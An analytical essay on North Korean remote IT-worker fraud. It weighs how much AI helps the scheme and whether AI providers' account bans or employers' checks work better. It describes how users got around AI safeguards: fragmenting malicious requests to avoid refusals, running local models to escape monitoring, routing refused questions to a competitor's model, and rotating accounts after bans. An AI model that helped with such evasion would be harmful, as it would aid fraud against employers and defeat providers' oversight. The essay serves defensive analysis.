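Headline figures about the scheme mostly count companies or applications. Gerut's article gives CrowdStrike's figures. Amazon has published two totals a year apart, reported in BBC News' *Amazon blocks 1,800 job applications from suspected North Korean agents* (2025) and DiMolfetta's *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives* (2026). The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026) reports a count by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future.

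| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Companies that hired North Korean workers | 12 months to about mid-2025 | More than 320, up 220% |
| Recorded Future | Companies to which one group applied | Late 2024 to early 2025 | Over 1,100 |
| Amazon | Suspected North Korean applications it blocked | To December 2025 | More than 1,800 |
| Amazon | Suspected North Korean attempts to get a job | To December 2026 | Nearly 3,900 |

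None of these counts separates workers who used AI from those who didn't. The 220 percent increase implies that CrowdStrike knew of about 100 such companies the year before. By August 2025 it was investigating about one incident a day. Gerut attributes most of the workers' success to automation, and CrowdStrike found them using AI to forge identities, track applications and write to colleagues. But CrowdStrike's count also depends on how many employers look for these workers and call the company when they find one. Over the same period, more employers were learning what to look for from arrests and official warnings.

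A large number of victims doesn't by itself show that the workers used AI. Christina Chapman's laptop farm served workers at 309 companies, and it operated mostly before ChatGPT was released.

Amazon's first total starts in April 2024, according to Newser's *Amazon* (2025). If both totals count the same thing, the company caught about 90 attempts a month until December 2025 and about 180 a month over the following year. The increase may be because more North Koreans applied or because Amazon became better at recognising them. The totals leave out anyone Amazon didn't catch.

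CJ Moses, an Amazon security executive, told DiMolfetta that applicants are using AI to make false work histories harder to spot. Amazon reads many résumés, so it is well placed to notice such a change. But the rising number of applicants it catches is not evidence of the change, because harder-to-spot histories would, if anything, lower that number.

Zorz (2026), in *Suspected North Korean IT workers reached onboarding at companies with open data*, reports that the security company Material Security found suspected workers starting jobs at firms where any new account could open sensitive files. A worker there would not have needed AI or hacking skills to read those files.

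## How much did AI add, and do account bans help?

Uplift is how much more someone can do with AI than without it. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic uses speed, scale and depth to try to measure the extra harm an actor causes. Anthropic wrote the definition for hacking, but it fits the IT worker scheme fairly well. Speed is how quickly a worker can produce a résumé or a piece of code, and scale is how many applications, personas and jobs he can handle at once. Depth can mean doing something he could not otherwise have done, such as getting through an interview in a language he barely speaks.

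Workers had some way of managing every stage before ChatGPT, so the fair comparison is with the older method.

| Stage | Older method | What AI adds | Main gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing an applicant | Copied work histories, documents altered in Photoshop | Names, portraits and backstories on request | Speed |
| Applying | Padded résumés written by hand | A new résumé for every listing | Scale |
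| Interviews | Text chat, or help from another person | Answers within seconds | Depth |
| Doing the job | The worker's own skill, or a colleague's | Code, explanations and fluent English | Speed, and depth for weaker workers |
| Receiving the laptop and pay | Facilitators | Recruiting posts and technical advice | Little |

### Where faster work becomes a new ability

AI mostly made the early stages quicker. Microsoft (2026) describes workers using AI tools to list culturally appropriate names and email formats and to pick out the required skills from job listings. The workers also used the app Faceswap to put their own faces on stolen identity documents, much as earlier workers had done in Photoshop.

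AI's effect on scale is easiest to see in the job applications. Recorded Future's *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations*, from August 2026, describes North Korean workers, probably based in China, who sometimes applied for 60 or more jobs a day. Tailoring 60 résumés by hand, at fifteen minutes each, would take 15 hours. Without AI, a worker could still have sent that many applications by reusing one résumé, but AI lets him tailor each one.

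AI let the operators pursue more jobs, but each of them could still attend only one call at a time. One operator managed at least four identities at once, and some interviews for one persona clashed with meetings at a company where another persona already worked. The operators tended to prioritize finding new work, and their managers complained about absences.

In interviews, ChatGPT's speed lets a worker with poor English give good answers that he couldn't give without help. Recorded Future obtained recordings in which operators paste the interviewer's transcribed question into ChatGPT and read out the reply. Such a worker could already write a good answer with a dictionary and an hour to spare, but not before the interviewer noticed the pause. A colleague could feed him answers or take the interview for him, but that takes up a second person's time.

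Microsoft found a similar change in daily tasks, with workers using AI to translate messages, keep a consistent tone, and answer technical questions "even in unfamiliar domains". Still, it calls AI a "force multiplier" and says that people keep control of the objectives and targets.

### Could the workers hold these jobs without AI?

Anthropic and Okta both argue that AI keeps unskilled workers in these jobs. Recorded Future makes the milder claim that AI helps operators perform credibly in roles "they may not fully understand".

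Recorded Future has the most direct evidence because it could watch the operators. They often repeated ChatGPT's answers word for word, even wrong ones. Recorded Future attributes this to poor English, a lack of expertise, or both. A competent programmer who reads English slowly might well read out a wrong answer under pressure, so the recordings are better evidence of a language barrier than of a lack of skill.

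In another recording, a manager praises an operator's coding but criticises a last-minute absence and poor communication. The operator may have been a good programmer, or the code may have come from ChatGPT or a colleague. During a meeting at one employer, an operator was in touch on Telegram with someone who seemed to be helping him with his work. The contact told him to look for an easy assignment, because it was the contact's birthday and they would be away.

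North Korean teams held software jobs for years before ChatGPT, so the scheme didn't need AI to make money. Officials still say many of the workers are highly skilled, and Fortune describes thousands of men trained in information technology. This doesn't rule out a newer group of less capable workers who depend on AI.

The scheme also still needs people outside North Korea. The security company Flare found in *Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat* that Western collaborators help workers get further into companies and stay there longer. That deeper access comes from borrowed identities. The two apparent facilitators in Recorded Future's investigation did work that a chatbot can't do, looking after company laptops.

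AI probably makes the most difference to workers with weak English or programming skills, but their number is unknown. If North Korea once kept such people at home and now sends them out, the gain could be large, as Anthropic suspects. But Anthropic gives no recruitment or training figures to show this has happened.

The available evidence does not include a comparison of similar teams with and without AI. Such a comparison would need to cover how many applications led to an offer, how long the jobs lasted, and how often employers fired the workers for poor performance. Nisos counted applications and offers for one cell, but only while that cell was using AI. Flare describes internal timesheets that track applications and work progress. If similar records survive from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, they could provide a baseline.

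Honest applicants use chatbots too, which would complicate even that comparison. If everyone's résumé improves, a North Korean worker may need AI just to keep up, and his chances of being hired may not rise.

Revenue estimates are too rough to show how much AI added. According to Fortune, the FBI estimates that the scheme earned from hundreds of millions of dollars to $1 billion over five years. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's range for 2024 is also wide, and a 20 or 30 percent increase due to AI would not be detectable in either estimate.

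### OpenAI's October 2025 findings

Two general findings in OpenAI's October 2025 report seem to support the more modest view. OpenAI wrote that the people it banned, across different kinds of operation, repeatedly added AI to their existing methods instead of building new ones around it. It also found no evidence that its models had given them "novel offensive capabilities". Derek B. Johnson, in CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, saw this as part of a long-running pattern in which hackers use AI to automate and improve established methods.

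The first finding fits the IT worker cases well. A script that writes résumés speeds up a fraud that already depended on false résumés.

The second finding, which OpenAI listed under cyber operations, is about hacking. An offensive capability would be something like a new way to break into a computer. Becoming able to talk with a manager in English isn't an offensive capability, but it may help a worker earn a salary.

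OpenAI also set a strict standard for what counts as new. In the case of a Russian-language malware developer, it asked whether its models had provided anything the users couldn't have got from other public sources. Help with an English email would never meet that standard, because translation tools and English textbooks are public too. Anthropic's definition compares what someone does with AI and without it, so the same email could count as considerable uplift. The two companies could therefore agree on what a worker did and still reach opposite conclusions about how much AI added.

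The finding has also become less accurate for hacking. In most of the cyber operations that Anthropic described in September 2026, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack itself. Some individuals ran campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. The techniques were still familiar, but they took much less labour. Hiring fraud also relies on familiar techniques and a lot of labour, so it could change in the same way, although Anthropic's report has no case that shows this.

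### Why refusals catch little

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and this had some effect in OpenAI's hacking cases. The Russian-language developer couldn't get ChatGPT to write openly malicious code, so he asked for harmless-looking pieces and probably put them together elsewhere.

Almost every step of hiring fraud looks harmless. Millions of people ask for a résumé tailored to a job listing or for help with a bug. Microsoft gives "help me respond to this email" as an example of what the workers might type, and their colleagues might type the same thing. Whether the request is fraudulent depends on who is sending the email, and the model's only evidence of that is usually what the user says.

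OpenAI calls such requests the gray zone, meaning they could be innocent or abusive depending on context. It says it looks for patterns in a user's behaviour instead of judging single exchanges.

Some of the workers' requests were more suspicious. A model could reasonably refuse to explain how to make an employer's laptop seem to be in another country, or to invent an excuse for a foreign login. But the user could present the request as a question about travel, or split it into several smaller ones. Anthropic found that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but that its safeguards worked less consistently once he had broken the work into fragments.

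Anthropic's dating-app case is closer to hiring fraud. The operator's instructions for Claude's personas looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app. Anthropic concluded that nobody could have detected the deception from any single conversation.

Looking at a whole account helps distinguish these operators from honest job seekers, few of whom need several identities. Recorded Future found that operators had made a separate custom version of ChatGPT for each persona, with saved instructions to answer interview questions in character. Many of these versions were named after the personas. The operators had also made one for writing senior engineers' résumés.

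Even so, a careers adviser might write dozens of résumés under different names, and a remote worker might have good reasons to ask about VPNs. An investigator needs to see several of these signs together before a ban is fair. The workers can also use a separate account for each persona. Each account would then look like it belonged to a single job applicant, and the company would have to connect the accounts through payment details, shared internet connections or a tip from outside.

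### The case for bans

OpenAI justifies its bans mainly by what it learned about the fraud. In June 2025, it wrote that the workers had probably built AI into every step to save effort, but that this "also increased their exposure". OpenAI could see the stages of the fraud together, and it shared its findings with other companies and the authorities.

That is an advantage, and warnings between AI companies can lead to action. For example, Anthropic found a Kenyan political campaign on its service after OpenAI warned it about people who had returned to OpenAI's platform.

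But OpenAI doesn't say what anyone did with its information about the IT workers, or whether it led to any arrests, closed bank accounts or dismissals. A ban also stops OpenAI from seeing how the account is used. Nisos instead learned more by continuing to talk to an applicant it suspected of being a North Korean IT worker.

In *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* (2025), written the day after OpenAI published its June report, the computer security writer Bruce Schneier said OpenAI's chance to observe malicious users would be "brief". He wrote that the models had been too weak a year earlier to be much use to them, and that in another year the users would be running models on their own computers, where no company could watch.

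A year and a half later, his forecast looks partly right. The South Korean security company Genians found that Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group, was running open models on its own machines, according to The Next Web's *North Korea’s hackers are building their own AI tools*. It used freely available programs such as Ollama and GPT4All. TechRadar's *Experts warn North Korean hackers are increasingly using AI* also describes this as a way to evade monitoring. Kimsuky isn't part of the IT worker scheme, and Genians' finding doesn't show that the workers have done the same, although anyone who can hold a programming job could easily install such a program.

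Anthropic ran into the same limit in Mali. A consultant had used Claude to design a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models, so Anthropic's ban stopped the design work but did not shut down the system.

Schneier was too pessimistic about how fast AI companies would lose sight of state-linked users. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes many from China, Iran and Russia who were still using Claude, often through VPNs or unauthorised resellers. They evidently thought the better model was worth the risk of being watched.

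The IT workers face a similar choice. A small model on a laptop can write a résumé, a reference or an excuse for a missed meeting, while the largest hosted models are most useful for difficult programming. Workers who split their tasks this way would run the incriminating requests on their own laptops and send OpenAI only the ones that look like ordinary work, which would give investigators less evidence.

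Malicious users already divide tasks between AI companies. In February 2026, OpenAI noted that they may use different models at different points in an operation. Anthropic found a platform for virus researchers that automatically sent a competitor's model the questions Claude would refuse. Each company sees less of the fraud when a team spreads its work across several of them.

Banned users also come back. OpenAI's June 2025 report described a Philippine political campaign whose operators seem to have tried several times to return. The people behind the virus research platform regained access to Claude within days of a ban in May 2026. A Bangladeshi propagandist rotated through 29 accounts. None of these were IT workers, but the workers routinely make and discard false identities as part of their work, so they should find it fairly easy to open a new ChatGPT account.

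Recorded Future's evidence can't show whether OpenAI's bans changed the workers' habits, because much of the activity it describes dates from late 2024 and 2025. Recorded Future does conclude that operators have repeatedly rebuilt after being exposed, easily replacing their personas and VPN connections.

Bans may still be worthwhile because they take the AI company little effort, interrupt the work for a while, and occasionally produce a useful lead. Showing that they do more than this would require a measurement, such as a team's applications or earnings in the months before and after a ban, and OpenAI hasn't published one.

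Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because the AI companies choose which cases to publish and judge the effect of their own products. For example, readers can't check OpenAI's flattering estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them. *Threat report*, an article on the German technology site heise, expresses surprise at how bluntly Anthropic described the harm done with its own product, and raises the question of whether its competitors would also admit to "massive loopholes". That bluntness is welcome, but outsiders still need to check the companies' claims. Recorded Future's recordings are more useful for this because they show ChatGPT being used in job interviews and don't come from OpenAI.

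### Bans compared with employers' checks

Employers can check for things that a chatbot can't supply. Recorded Future recommends comparing applicants with their government identity documents on live video, requiring a signature in person when the laptop arrives, and regularly checking that the laptop's location matches where the employee logs in from. These checks work the same way whether the applicant used ChatGPT, a local model or no AI.

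Checks also catch people, as the Huntress cases and Amazon's blocked applications show, though sometimes late. One applicant got through at Amazon, according to ITPro's *Fake North Korean IT workers are rampant*, and all five people in the Huntress cases had jobs before anyone identified them. Employers therefore have good reason to keep checking after the first day.

Workers adapt to these checks too. In September 2024, British sanctions officials listed a refusal to appear on video as a warning sign, but the operators in Recorded Future's recordings were willing to turn their cameras on. Others pay Americans to take drug tests or give fingerprints in their place. Using a stand-in is harder than opening a new chatbot account, because the worker has to find someone, pay them and trust them not to talk.

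The two measures also differ in what the worker loses. In one exchange Recorded Future saw, a facilitator reported that an administrator had locked a company laptop. The operator seems to have given up on the job, because he told the facilitator to try reinstalling the operating system so that they could sell the laptop. Some workers also lost their jobs because of the arrest of the facilitator Oleksandr Didenko. There is no published case of a worker losing a job because an AI company closed his account.

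AI companies could still make the employers' checks more effective. A worker who asks ChatGPT to tailor a résumé often pastes in the job listing, so OpenAI may know the persona's name and where the worker plans to apply. If OpenAI shared this with the employer, the employer could examine that applicant closely instead of treating every applicant as a suspect. OpenAI's June 2025 report does not mention warning any employers.
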